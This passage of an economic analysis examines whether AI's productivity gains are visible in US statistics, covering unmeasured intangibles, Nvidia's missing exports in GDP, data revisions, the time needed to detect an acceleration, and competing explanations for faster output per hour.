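Brynjolfsson and colleagues used share prices to estimate output that has no recorded price. Across American listed companies, they found that an extra dollar of R&D capital was associated with about $1.90 to $3.00 of extra market value, depending on the statistical model. They attribute the excess over a dollar to unmeasured intangibles and the cost of making changes quickly. Share prices also reflect market power and investors' enthusiasm, so the method is risky during an AI boom.

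They also asked whether AI could explain why US GDP growth was 0.55 percentage points a year lower in 2010–17 than in 2000–07. That difference is $107 billion on GDP of $19.5 trillion. Corporate AI investment was $26–39 billion in 2016, so explaining the slowdown would require $2.70 to $4.10 of unmeasured investment for each measured dollar. They thought this possible for 2017 but unlikely for earlier years, when AI spending was much smaller.

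The hurdle should be higher. Hidden investment of $107 billion every year would make measured GDP too low every year, but would reduce its growth only in the first year. To take 0.55 points off growth for seven years, hidden investment would have to increase by about $107 billion each year, reaching roughly $750 billion by 2017, which is far more than AI can have accounted for.

Computers and software in general are a stronger case. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimated that counting the related intangibles would raise the level of US TFP at the end of 2017 by 15.9 per cent.

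### Why a large revision can barely change growth

BEA made a correction of this kind in 2013, when it began to count R&D and some other intellectual property as investment. SemiAnalysis says this added about $3.6 trillion to output in the 1990s, nearly 30 per cent of GDP in 2000, and uses it to suggest how much the statistics could be missing now. But that percentage compares ten years of additions with one year of GDP. Over the decade, the revision added an average of about 3 per cent of GDP a year.

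Growth changed much less, as SemiAnalysis acknowledges. If the newly counted investment is 3 per cent of previously measured GDP at both the start and the end of a decade, the revision raises GDP by 3 per cent in every year and leaves its growth rate alone. If the share rises from 3.0 to 3.3 per cent, the effect on growth is

ln(1.033 ÷ 1.030) ÷ 10 years = 0.03 points a year

Counting AI-related reorganisation as investment could have a larger effect for a while, because firms are starting from a low base. If this investment rose from zero to 3 per cent of GDP in five years, it would add about 0.6 points a year to growth over that period. Once the share stopped rising, the extra growth would stop, even if firms kept spending at the same rate.

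### Consumer benefit and the size of the gap

Many claims about unmeasured AI value concern consumer surplus, the difference between what a buyer would have been willing to pay and the price. If someone would pay $50 for a $20 subscription, GDP counts the $20 and leaves out the other $30, as it always has for every product. Byrne (2016) compares the benefit of free online services to the benefit of watching television or playing soccer with one's children, which require mostly time rather than money.

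GDP misses much of the benefit of chatbots, but it also missed much of the benefit of television, so the omission alone is not very informative. Under the timing test used for construction, an omission can distort a comparison of growth rates only if it grows faster than it did before.

A separate measure is probably better for assessing living standards. In *GDPb*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues propose one based on experiments in which people choose between keeping a service and receiving money to give it up. They estimate that the benefits of Facebook alone would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to growth in this measure. This estimate can't simply be added to the free-content imputation, which values services at what they cost to provide.

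The best-known test of whether unmeasured digital output is large enough to matter is by Syverson (2017), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*. US labour productivity growth fell from 2.8 per cent a year in 1995–2004 to 1.3 per cent in 2005–15, and some economists thought that the statistics were missing the value of smartphones and social networks. Syverson worked out how much they would have to be missing. In the 2016 working-paper version, he used a slowdown of 0.324 per cent a quarter for the whole economy, which over 43 quarters comes to

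$18.06 trillion × (1.00324⁴³ − 1) = $2.7 trillion a year

or $8,400 for every American. The published version puts the missing output at $3 trillion or more.

Most estimates of the consumer surplus from internet-linked technology were less than a tenth of the missing output. The highest was about a third, and depended on generous assumptions about the value of people's time online. Some of that surplus must already have existed in 2004, so not all of it could help explain a later slowdown. Syverson also found that productivity had slowed in many other rich countries, and that the slowdown was no larger where digital technology made up more of the economy.

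His method can be applied to AI, but his result can't, because the surplus estimates predate chatbots and the slowdown he was explaining began in the mid-2000s. If AI caused GDP growth to be understated by one percentage point a year, the missing output in a $31 trillion economy would be about $310 billion after one year and $1.6 trillion after five. Suppose 100 million Americans each save two hours a week with free chatbots and value an hour at $15. The benefit would be $156 billion a year, enough to account for half of the missing output after one year but only a tenth after five.

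Syverson also calculated that for mismeasurement to explain the whole slowdown, the real value added of digital industries would have had to grow six times as much as the statistics showed, which seemed implausible. Gaps of that size no longer seem implausible for AI companies, given how fast their prices appear to be falling. But when AI companies sell to other businesses, most of the error cancels out of GDP, as with the bank's AI purchases.

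Syverson's calculation doesn't rule out a J-curve either. Syverson, one of the three economists who proposed the J-curve, was testing whether consumers get far more from digital products than they pay for. The J-curve depends on how much staff time goes into building assets inside firms, so a better test would be to ask firms how many hours they spend on retraining and redesign, and whether those hours are increasing.

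## Finding AI value recorded in the wrong country, industry or input

US GDP leaves out most of the value that Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, adds to its products, even though customers pay for the chips, which isn't true of free chatbots. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) estimates that this omission lowered measured US growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year.

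### How Nvidia's exports go missing

GDP equals domestic spending plus exports minus imports. Domestic investment includes spending on foreign-made servers, so statisticians subtract that spending as imports to leave only what the country itself produced. The subtraction doesn't mean that buying from abroad makes a country poorer.

Nvidia designs chips in the United States and pays contractors, such as the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, to make them. It usually sells the finished chips abroad to companies that build servers. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, uses a simplified example:

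1. Nvidia pays its foreign contractors $10,000 to make a chip.
2. A foreign server maker pays Nvidia $40,000 for the chip.
3. An American data centre owner pays the server maker $50,000 for the chip, which is now part of a server.

The contractors add $10,000 of value, Nvidia adds $40,000 − $10,000 = $30,000, and the server maker adds $50,000 − $40,000 = $10,000. US GDP should therefore rise by $30,000.

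| | What GDP should include | What GDP does include |
|---|---|---|
| Investment by the data centre owner | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Exports of Nvidia's value added | +$30,000 | $0 |
| Imports of the server | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Effect on GDP | +$30,000 | $0 |

The price of the imported server includes Nvidia's $30,000, so subtracting that price counts Nvidia's work as foreign. Recording an export of $30,000 would correct this, but nobody does. Under international guidelines, the United States should record trade when goods change owner, even if they never cross its border. It would then record importing the chip for $10,000, exporting it for $40,000 and importing the server for $50,000, and GDP would rise by 50,000 + 40,000 − 10,000 − 50,000 = $30,000.

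The same $30,000 would be missing if the server went to a data centre in France. The United States would have no investment or import to record, but its statistics would still omit Nvidia's export.

The omission depends on where Nvidia sells the chip. If Nvidia imported the chip into the United States for $10,000 and sold it there for $40,000, US GDP would include the $30,000 markup. Apple does roughly this with iPhones sold in the United States, importing them at the price it pays its manufacturer and adding its markup there. When Apple sells iPhones abroad, its foreign affiliates usually send the markup back as a payment for intellectual property, which counts as a US export.

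Epoch AI looked for Nvidia's value in the other export categories and didn't find it. TSMC pays nothing for Nvidia's designs, so there is no export of intellectual property. Another category, merchanting, covers goods that a company buys and resells abroad in the same condition. Nvidia's chips don't qualify because its contractors package and test the bare silicon before Nvidia sells it. Taiwan follows the international guidelines and counts only what Nvidia pays Taiwanese firms, so Nvidia's margin isn't in Taiwan's GDP either. The US accounts treat the value as foreign, but no other country seems to count it.

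BEA told Epoch AI that customs documents don't contain the data it would need on these sales and purchases, because the goods don't cross the US border, and that the information isn't available from other sources. This supports Epoch AI's explanation of why the value is missing, but it doesn't confirm the estimate of 0.3 points, which BEA couldn't check without the same data.

The problem is old. BEA (2014) described the guidelines for "factoryless" producers and said it had no plans to apply them in its main accounts. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) was considering a related change to industry classification that would have counted such companies as manufacturers. EPI's *OMB Should Withdraw Proposed Revisions to U.S. Manufacturing and Trade Statistics* objected that this would artificially inflate US manufacturing by including companies such as Apple and Nike. OMB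 dropped the change in August 2014, in its *2017 North American Industry Classification System (NAICS) Revision*. New international guidelines in 2025 made the recommended treatment more explicit, but BEA took five years to implement the previous set.

### Checking the 0.3 points

Since nobody collects data on the missing sales, Epoch AI used Nvidia's operating profit from its US business as a substitute. Suppose that, for each chip in the example, Nvidia also spends $4,000 on research in the United States and $2,000 on managing its supply chain from there. Its operating profit is

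$40,000 − $10,000 − $4,000 − $2,000 = $24,000

The missing export value is still $30,000. GDP already counts the research as a separate investment, so there is no reason to deduct its cost from the value of the chips. Operating profit, which deducts that cost, therefore understates the missing value by a fifth in this example.

Other errors make the estimate too high. If Nvidia imports some chips at cost and sells them in the United States, GDP already includes its profit on them. If a quarter of its profit came from such sales, the estimate would fall from 0.3 points to about 0.23. Profit also rises when Nvidia charges more for the same chip, but with a good price index that increase would not count as real output. Epoch AI says it is unclear whether the estimate is too high or too low overall, which seems right.

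Nvidia earned about $120 billion before tax in the United States between January 2025 and January 2026, or roughly 0.4 per cent of GDP. That is about how far measured GDP falls short, but the error in growth depends on how much the shortfall widens. In a $31 trillion economy, a growth error of 0.3 percentage points means the shortfall grew by about $93 billion in a year. If Nvidia's profit stopped growing, measured GDP would still be too low, but its growth rate would be correct. If the profit fell, measured growth would be too high.

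Epoch AI projects an error of 1.78 percentage points by the end of 2028 if Nvidia's profit keeps growing exponentially. In a $35 trillion economy, that would be about $620 billion of extra profit in one year. If that increase doubled Nvidia's profit, the total would be $1.24 trillion, about ten times its 2025 level. The projection shows how large the omission could become, but it's a poor forecast of GDP errors because competition could reduce Nvidia's margins and moving server production to the United States could bring more of its sales into GDP.

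Gross domestic income (GDI) provides another check. It adds up the wages, profits and taxes from production in the United States, so it includes what Nvidia earns from designing chips. In theory GDI and GDP are equal. If the Nvidia exports missing from GDP were the only difference between them, GDI should recently have grown about 0.3 percentage points a year faster than GDP.

BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that GDI grew at an annual rate of 4.4 per cent in the third quarter and GDP at 4.3 per cent. In the second quarter, the rates were 2.3 and 2.2 per cent. These differences of 0.1 percentage points are too small to be useful, and revisions to GDI growth have been larger. Two months earlier, BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) had raised second-quarter GDI growth to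 2.6 per cent from an earlier estimate of 2.2.

GDI has errors too, partly because people underreport their income to the tax authorities. In the first quarter of 2026 it was 0.9 per cent lower than GDP despite including Nvidia's profit, so other errors must more than offset the profit that GDP omits. Switching from GDP to GDI would fix this omission but wouldn't necessarily give a better estimate of growth.

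The Nvidia gap also lowers measured productivity growth, because the statistics include the hours worked by Nvidia's American staff and the servers that data centres buy but omit most of the value of the chip designs from output. An error of 0.3 percentage points in output growth therefore takes about 0.3 points off both labour productivity growth and TFP growth. Those 0.3 points are nearly half of average US TFP growth since 1997.

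### Gross and net contributions of AI investment

Estimates of how much AI investment adds to growth differ mainly because some economists subtract imported equipment and others don't. A spending category's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its share of GDP times its growth rate. If investment worth 4 per cent of GDP grows by 25 per cent a year, it adds about one percentage point to GDP growth before imports are subtracted.

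The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of US growth in the first half of 2025, though they made up only 4 per cent of GDP. Fortune (2025) also reported his warning that growth probably wouldn't have been close to zero without this investment. Some of the money and workers would have gone elsewhere without the boom, and the 92 per cent includes imported equipment.

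In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Federal Reserve Board economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) estimated the contribution of software, data centres, power facilities and computers after subtracting net imports of computers and parts. Axios reports their figures for two quarters in *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). The Dutch bank ING's estimates compare each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier (Knightley, 2026, *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*).

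| Estimate | Period | Before subtracting imports | After subtracting imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpinelli and colleagues | Q1 2025 | over 1 point | 0.3 points |
| Soto and colleagues | Q4 2025 | 0.75 points | 0.14 points |
| Soto and colleagues | Q1 2026 | 1.18 points | 0.73 points |
| Knightley | Year to Q2 2026 | 44% of growth | 36% of growth |

Carpinelli and colleagues put the net figures at 0.6 points for the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2 points for the third, so AI investment was a significant source of growth in some quarters and a minor one in others. Knightley's percentages vary less because they cover a full year. Knightley's gross figure rises from 44 to 50 per cent with a broader definition of technology investment.

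None of the estimates isolates AI. Investment in computers includes ordinary office machines, and most software is unrelated to chatbots. Epoch AI partly addresses this by extending the 2015–22 trend in computer investment and attributing only the growth above it to AI. This works well while AI accounts for most of the change, but the old trend becomes a less reliable baseline each year.

The Fed economists also had to guess how many of the imported computers went to businesses, since consumers buy computers too. They multiplied computer imports by the share of capital goods in imports of capital and consumer goods. If that share is 60 per cent, a rise in computer imports that would subtract 1.0 point from growth subtracts only 0.6. But if nearly all the extra imports were servers for data centres, the correct subtraction would be close to 1.0, and the Fed's estimate of the net contribution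 would be too high.

The Nvidia gap makes net estimates too low. In the chip example, the gross contribution is $50,000, the measured net contribution is zero, and the correct one is $30,000. Adding 0.3 percentage points to the Fed's net figures would give about 0.4 points for the last quarter of 2025 and 1.0 for the first quarter of 2026. These are probably upper estimates because the Fed reduced its subtraction for imports. Seven months before Epoch AI tried to measure the gap, Carpinelli and colleagues warned in a footnote that the accounts might miss American value in hardware made abroad.

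Goldman Sachs also found a gap using a different method, as Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *AI has added $160 billion to ‘true GDP’ since 2022*. Its economists started with company revenues, removed price increases and foreign production, and estimated that AI had added $160 billion to the economy. They thought measured GDP included only $45 billion of this. According to Lichtenberg, they explained the gap by saying that GDP counts a semiconductor only when someone buys the finished laptop. That would only delay the recording of a chip's value. Nvidia's missing exports may account for part of the $115 billion difference, since company revenues include Nvidia's sales.

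*US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. Because imports of AI-related goods also surged, that growth rate alone is a poor guide to how much the purchases added to American production.

### Spending on data centres and gains from using them

Even a correct estimate of how much AI investment adds to GDP wouldn't measure what people gain from using AI. A data centre affects the economy first through the spending to build it and then, once it is running, through capital deepening. TFP can also rise if the data centre's customers get more from AI than they pay for it.

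Suppose a company builds a data centre for $100 million, including $70 million of imported servers with no American content. In the second year it sells $60 million of AI services to an insurer, which uses them to sell households $75 million more insurance with the same staff. For simplicity, the data centre has no running costs, and its income exactly covers wear on the servers and a normal return on its capital.

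| Contribution to GDP | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| American building work and equipment | $30 million | 0 |
| Data centre's value added (capital deepening) | 0 | $60 million |
| Insurer's gain beyond the cost of AI (TFP) | 0 | $15 million |
| Total | $30 million | $75 million |

The $30 million is pay and profit for the construction companies and equipment makers. It does not measure how useful the insurer will find the AI.

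Now suppose the AI is useless and the insurer sells no extra insurance, but still pays the $60 million. The data centre's value added is still $60 million, but the insurer's falls by $60 million, so the AI adds nothing to GDP in the second year. Measured TFP falls because the economy uses more capital to produce the same output. An AI company's rising sales therefore don't prove that its business customers have become more productive.

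Carpinelli and colleagues expect sales from new data centres to add about as much to GDP as the spending to build them. A rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building, and rents for $6.6–10.1 million a year, with running costs of about $0.2 million. At those prices, a fully used rack pays for itself in about a year. But the rent adds directly to GDP only when the services go to final buyers, and the economists assume that a large share of the services currently does.

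That assumption looks doubtful for American households. Knightley cites bank data suggesting that 2–3 per cent of them pay for AI tools, typically $20–30 a month. With about 130 million households, the middle of those ranges gives

130 million × 0.025 × $25 × 12 = about $1 billion a year

US companies spend roughly $400 billion a year on computing equipment. Training new AI models counts as investment and may be the largest final use of data centres, which also include exports and government purchases among their final uses. If so, much of the data centres' direct contribution to GDP would still come from AI companies developing more AI, and would not be evidence that their customers had become more productive.

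### Does prefabrication explain construction's decline?

Statistics can also misplace construction output. Building a roof frame on site counts as construction, but if a factory builds it, the value and hours of that work count as manufacturing. GDP includes the work either way, but construction productivity can fall if the work that moves to factories was more productive than the work that stays on site.

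Suppose a house takes 2,000 hours to build and produces $100,000 of value added, or $50 an hour. Framing takes 400 of those hours and produces $30,000, or $75 an hour. If a factory takes over the framing, construction is left with $70,000 of value added and 1,600 hours of work, or $43.75 an hour. Construction's measured productivity falls by 12.5 per cent, although nobody on the site works less efficiently.

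Explaining the whole 40 per cent fall in value added per worker since 1970 this way would require a huge shift. If a third of construction's hours had moved to factories, that work would have to have been 1.8 times as productive as the average:

(1 − 1.8 × ⅓) ÷ (1 − ⅓) = 0.6

Builders would also be spending much more on components. If the house in the example sells for $250,000, buying the frame for $30,000 raises purchased inputs from 60 to 72 per cent of revenue. But Goolsbee and Syverson calculated that the purchased-input share fell from 60.5 to 48.9 per cent, while labour's share rose from 33.6 to 41.9 per cent.

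Payments to subcontractors count as purchased inputs, so a fall in subcontracting could hide a rise in prefabrication. But if prefabricated parts had risen by 12 percentage points as a share of revenue while total purchased inputs fell by 11.6, other purchases would have had to fall by almost 24 points. That seems unlikely in an industry that still relies so heavily on subcontractors.

Goolsbee and Syverson also calculated that builders have needed more purchased inputs per unit of real output since the late 1960s. This could mean that builders are buying more finished components, as the prefabrication theory suggests, but it could also mean that real output is understated, because the calculation uses construction's disputed price index. The share of revenue spent on purchased inputs is a better test because it needs no price index.

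Complete factory-built homes also seem to have become less common. By a rough estimate without a firm published source, their share of new US homes fell from about a third to 5 per cent. If even the direction is right, this work moved from factories to building sites, the opposite of what the theory requires. The shift could have made housebuilding as a whole less efficient, but that would be a real loss of productivity, not an accounting error. Factories may still have taken over more of the work on parts such as roof frames, but the fall in purchased inputs makes it unlikely that this explains much of construction's decline.

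## Separating AI's effect from noise, revisions and other causes

On 5 November 2026, BLS announced that US labour productivity had grown at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter. On 8 December it raised the estimate to 4.9 per cent, the highest since 2020. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) revised output growth up by 1.2 percentage points, which accounts for nearly all of the change.

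The extra output came from BEA's upward revision of GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 per cent (Mutikani 2026, Reuters). *How large are long-term revisions to estimates of U.S. labor productivity growth?*, by BLS economists Glaser, Meyer and colleagues (2024), explains that the productivity figure covers the business sector, which is about 75 per cent of GDP, and that the rest of GDP changes much less in revisions. An upward revision of 0.9 points to GDP growth therefore adds 0.9 ÷ 0.75 = 1.2 points to business-sector output growth.

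Annualized rates make these changes look bigger than they are. Productivity growth at an annualized rate of 4.9 per cent is 1.2 per cent in the quarter, and 3.6 per cent is 0.9, so the difference is 0.3 per cent of output. Growth over four quarters is a steadier measure. BLS first estimated it at 2.1 per cent and then at 2.4.

| Period | Labour productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| Q3 2025 to Q3 2026 | 2.4% |
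| Q4 2019 to Q3 2026 | 2.3% |
| Q4 2007 to Q4 2019 | 1.5% |
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |

Productivity growth in the latest year was much faster than in the 2010s but ordinary for the period since 1947. Some of the improvement came too early for generative AI to have caused it. The annual index in BLS's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* rose by about 2.0 per cent a year from 2019 to 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022.

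### How much early estimates change

BLS also revised the estimates for two other recent quarters, but downwards.

| Quarter | First estimate | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8%, then 1.6% |
| Q1 2026 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Q3 2026 | 3.6% | 4.9% |

investingLive (2026) reported the fourth-quarter revisions and Quartz (2026) reported the first-quarter one. Changes of this size are normal. BLS publishes three scheduled estimates for each quarter, and about 80 per cent of the time the third differs from the first by between −1.0 and +1.4 points. Revisions to growth over four quarters are much smaller. Their standard deviation is 0.32 points, compared with 1.04 for a single quarter. The third estimate for the third quarter of 2026 is due in February 2027.

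Productivity growth estimates keep changing for years after they are first published. Glaser and colleagues tracked the estimates for each quarter from 2000 to 2015 for five years after the first one. The average revision, ignoring its direction, was 1.64 percentage points. Average growth was 2.18 per cent in the first estimates and 1.86 per cent in the final ones. The average squared revision was 56 per cent as large as the variance of final growth, so a good deal of the apparent change in productivity growth in the first estimates was error.

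BLS's first third-quarter estimates were later revised down by about one point on average. A large downward revision to the 4.9 per cent would not be unusual, but subtracting a point from the 2026 figure on this basis would be rash, because many of the later revisions came from BEA's annual updates, which have since moved from summer to autumn.

Revisions can also change the count of hours. American Action Forum's *Revisions Published With (Thankfully) Little Fanfare* (2026) describes a preliminary BLS finding that employers had 79,000 fewer jobs in March 2026 than the agency had estimated from its surveys. The final correction is due in February 2027. With roughly 160 million jobs in the country, a correction of that size would lower employment by only 0.05 per cent and raise measured productivity by about the same amount.

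### How long a real acceleration takes to detect

Even after every revision, productivity growth varies a lot from year to year. It was 5.5 per cent in 2020 and −1.6 per cent in 2022. A permanent rise from 1.5 to 2.5 per cent could easily go unnoticed among changes of that size. The number of years needed to detect a rise is roughly

n = ((1.645 + 0.84) × s ÷ d)²

where:

- d is the acceleration, in percentage points a year.
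- s is the standard deviation of annual growth, which measures how far growth in a typical year is from its average.
- 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent when nothing has changed.
- 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real acceleration.

With s at 1.5 points, a one-point acceleration takes (2.485 × 1.5 ÷ 1)² ≈ 14 years to detect. In the BLS annual index from 1987 to 2024, growth averages 2.04 per cent and s is 1.45 points, so 1.5 is a sensible round figure. But the result is sensitive to the choice of years.

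| Years used to estimate s | s | Half-point rise | One-point rise | Two-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round figure | 1.50 | 56 years | 14 years | 3.5 years |
| 1988–2024 | 1.45 | 52 years | 13 years | 3.2 years |
| 1988–2024 without 2020 and 2022 | 1.22 | 37 years | 9 years | 2.3 years |
| 2010–19 | 0.96 | 23 years | 6 years | 1.4 years |

The longest waits may be too pessimistic because the full period includes the computer boom, so its s includes a real change in average growth as well as noise. The last row assumes that future growth will be as steady as it was in the 2010s, which may be too optimistic.

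The formula also assumes that growth jumps once and stays higher, and that one year's deviation from the average is unrelated to the next year's. If AI raises growth gradually, detection takes longer. If good and bad years tend to alternate, as when businesses reopen after a lockdown, the average becomes reliable in fewer years.

A more serious problem is that the formula treats the old average as known exactly. Suppose an economist estimates it from the 12 years between 2008 and 2019. Allowing for the error in that estimate, and with s at 1.45, the smallest acceleration that she could detect with 80 per cent probability is

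2.485 × 1.45 × √(1/12) = 1.04 points

even if she waits forever. With s at 0.96, she could detect a one-point rise after about 11 years instead of six.

Quarterly data don't help much. They provide four times as many observations, but Glaser and colleagues found that final quarterly growth had a standard deviation of 2.90 points, twice the 1.45 points for annual growth. In the formula, the larger standard deviation cancels the gain from the extra observations.

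For the years since ChatGPT's release, BLS's *Nonfarm Business Sector* series, as of August 2026, showed productivity growth of 2.1 per cent in 2023, 2.9 in 2024 and 2.3 in 2025. The average of 2.4 per cent is 0.9 points above the 1.5 per cent of the previous business cycle. With s at 1.45, the gap over three years would have to be 1.645 × 1.45 ÷ √3 = 1.4 points to pass the test. With the lower s of 0.96, the required gap is 0.9 points, so the result is borderline.

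Starting in 2022 instead lowers the average to 1.45 per cent, because productivity fell by 1.5 per cent that year. There are good reasons to start in 2023 when studying generative AI, but growth is often fast after a fall, and an average that begins just afterwards includes the recovery but not the fall.

### How economists resolved the computer puzzle

Economists faced a similar problem with the computer productivity puzzle of 1987–2000. Highfill and Samuels describe how it ended only after several things had happened.

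Productivity growth really did rise. In today's BLS index it averaged 1.6 per cent a year in 1988–95 and 3.1 per cent in 1996–2004. With an acceleration that large, the detection formula gives

(2.485 × 1.45 ÷ 1.56)² ≈ 5 years

from 1996, or about the end of 2000. Economists reached a consensus in the early 2000s, so the formula does quite well here. In 1996 and 1997 growth was 2.1 and 1.9 per cent, and a sceptic would have had every right to shrug.

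The statistics changed as well. In January 1996 BEA adopted chain-type measures of output, which regularly update the prices used to weight different products. Suppose a computer costs $5,000 in the base year and an equally good one costs $1,000 eight years later. With fixed base-year prices, each later computer still counts as $5,000 of output, which gives a booming industry too much weight. Chain-type measures reduce that weight, so the switch tended to lower measured growth in the years after the base year. Counting software as investment and using more hedonic prices tended to raise measured output. BLS also began to measure the services firms get from information technology, which let economists separate capital deepening from TFP.

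Most economists concluded that making computers and related equipment was the main source of TFP growth in the mid-1990s and early 2000s, and that producing and investing in information technology accounted for over a quarter of economic growth. They found little evidence that users of the technology gained anything beyond the return on their equipment.

The puzzle is a reason to be patient, since it involved a technology that took 13 years to show up in the data, but other technologies presumably never showed up at all.

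### Brynjolfsson's case for a take-off

In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists who proposed the J-curve, argued in the *Financial Times* that AI's productivity gains had become visible. His argument, which Carrigan (2026), in *The AI-productivity pay off is here and it’s slightly terrifying*, quotes at length, was that:

1. BLS had lowered its estimate of job growth by about 403,000.
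2. Real GDP had nevertheless grown strongly, including at a rate of 3.7 per cent in the fourth quarter of 2025.
3. More output from less labour means higher productivity, which he estimated had grown by about 2.7 per cent in 2025.

This was nearly double the 1.4 per cent average of the previous decade. He concluded that firms were leaving the investment phase of the J-curve and starting to benefit.

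The arithmetic in the third step is sound, but the figures in the first two are weak evidence. A correction of 403,000 jobs is about 0.25 per cent of US employment, so it could add only about a quarter of a percentage point to productivity. Most of the apparent jump had to come from output, and the output estimates got weaker. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, puts GDP growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 at 0.2 per cent in BEA's current data.

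The first official estimate of productivity growth for 2025 was 2.2 per cent (BLS, *Productivity and Costs*, March 2026), which BLS later raised to 2.3. Brynjolfsson's figure of 2.7 per cent was closer to growth from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025, which BLS first estimated at 2.8 per cent, so it wasn't unreasonable when he published it. But productivity grew faster in 2024 than in 2025, which weakens the claim that the take-off came in 2025.

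Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, said that "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). He saw no sign of it in employment, productivity or inflation figures, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the biggest technology firms. This is evidence against the claim that the gains are already obvious, but it doesn't show that they are absent, since a half-point acceleration in productivity growth would be almost invisible in the data.

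The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* raises the possibility that spending on AI infrastructure, rather than the use of AI, drove GDP growth. It also points out that Brynjolfsson co-founded Workhelix, which helps businesses adopt AI. He acknowledged that the data are noisy and that confirming a trend would take several more quarters. By the calculation above, several quarters would be enough only if the acceleration were enormous.

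TFP data give little support to the claim that the J-curve's harvest phase has begun. In that phase, measured TFP growth should rise as earlier reorganisation starts to raise output. BLS (2026) reports that TFP grew by 0.8 per cent in 2025 and that its growth had slowed in each of the last two years. Brynjolfsson could reply that firms are benefiting from old projects while starting even bigger ones, which would hold measured TFP down. That is possible, but showing it would require separate evidence on how much firms are spending to reorganise.

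### Other reasons for output per hour to rise

If productivity growth really has increased, AI is only one of several possible causes.

**Business-cycle intensity.** A warehouse's staff normally pack 8,000 parcels in 800 hours. During a busy month they pack 8,800 in the same hours because they spend no time waiting for orders. Labour productivity rises by 10 per cent, then falls back when demand does. The warehouse has no new technology, but ordinary TFP also rises because staff hours and the number of machines are unchanged.

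**Workforce mix.** A consultancy has 50 junior staff who each produce $40 an hour and 50 senior staff who produce $80, so the average is $60. If it stops replacing juniors and their number falls to 40, the average becomes

(40 × $40 + 50 × $80) ÷ 90 = $62.20

The firm's output per hour is 3.7 per cent higher because it stopped hiring juniors, although nobody works any better and the firm produces less. AI could be the reason it stopped hiring them, but the figure would rise by the same amount if the reason were a bad year or higher interest rates.

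**Investment demand.** Building data centres raises GDP, but it also takes hours of work, so it doesn't automatically raise output per hour. The Decoder's objection therefore needs another step, which may be that the spending moves work towards industries with high output per hour. If average output is $80 an hour and 1 per cent of hours move from work with average output to designing AI systems, which produces $240 an hour, the national average rises by 2 per cent to $81.60. The AI boom would have caused this increase without anyone outside the AI industry gaining from using AI.

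Investment demand was strong in the third quarter of 2026. Rainey reports BEA's first estimates, which show that business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 per cent, the fastest since 2020, and software investment at 9.6 per cent. Consumer spending also grew by 3.8 per cent, so the growth did not come only from data centres.

**Hours measurement.** As in construction, a growing undercount of workers would raise measured output per hour. The US economist Dean Baker attributes slower labour force growth to tighter immigration policy, so weak job growth need not be a sign of automation. Immigration could also affect the error in hours if more undocumented workers move into informal jobs that employers don't report, because part of their output may still appear in their employers' sales while their hours go uncounted.

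Comparing productivity measures can help to separate these causes. The San Francisco Fed publishes utilisation-adjusted TFP, a version of TFP that also tries to remove the effect of the business cycle, as The Overshoot explains.

| Cause | Labour productivity | Ordinary TFP | Utilisation-adjusted TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| More equipment per worker | Rises | No change | No change |
| Fewer junior staff | Rises | No change | No change |
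| Staff and machines working harder | Rises | Rises | No change |
| Growing undercount of hours | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Better methods, with or without AI | Rises | Rises | Rises |

The table assumes that each adjustment works perfectly, which it won't. In the annual data for 2025, labour productivity grew by 2.2 per cent and TFP by 0.8 per cent. By these estimates, most of the growth in output per hour came from using more or better inputs. Extra capital and changes in the workforce added 1.4 points. Some of that capital was AI equipment and software, so this isn't evidence that AI contributed nothing.

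The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses the same comparison. Its model assumes that the economy switches between long periods of high and low productivity growth, and estimates the probability that it is in a high-growth period. At the end of 2025, the probability was 57 per cent using labour productivity and 21 per cent using utilisation-adjusted TFP. The model can give a result sooner than the detection formula because it assumes that growth is always in one of two states and uses decades of data to estimate both. If AI produced a kind of growth unlike either, the model might misclassify it.

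The two economists also reran the model as if it were 1997, leaving out all later years. The probabilities were rising but far from conclusive, and labour productivity gave a more optimistic signal than TFP then too. They see this as grounds for "cautious optimism". The resemblance is weak evidence, since they chose 1997 because a boom followed. A fairer test would count how often labour productivity ran ahead of TFP in this way without a boom following.

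The 57 per cent estimate is also out of date. It predates the exceptionally strong third quarter of 2026, and BEA now puts GDP growth at the end of 2025 close to zero. In *The AI Moment?* (February 2026), San Francisco Fed president Daly called AI's effect on productivity uncertain and said policymakers needed to look for early indicators.

### Did industries that use more AI speed up?

Comparing industries can help avoid some of these problems. If AI is raising productivity, productivity should be growing faster in industries that use AI heavily, whereas a national measurement error or boom might affect all industries.

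*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), a Kansas City Fed study, compares productivity growth in each industry with the share of its firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI. Between late 2023 and mid-2025, productivity typically grew about 2 percentage points a year faster in industries where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher. AI use accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in productivity growth between industries.

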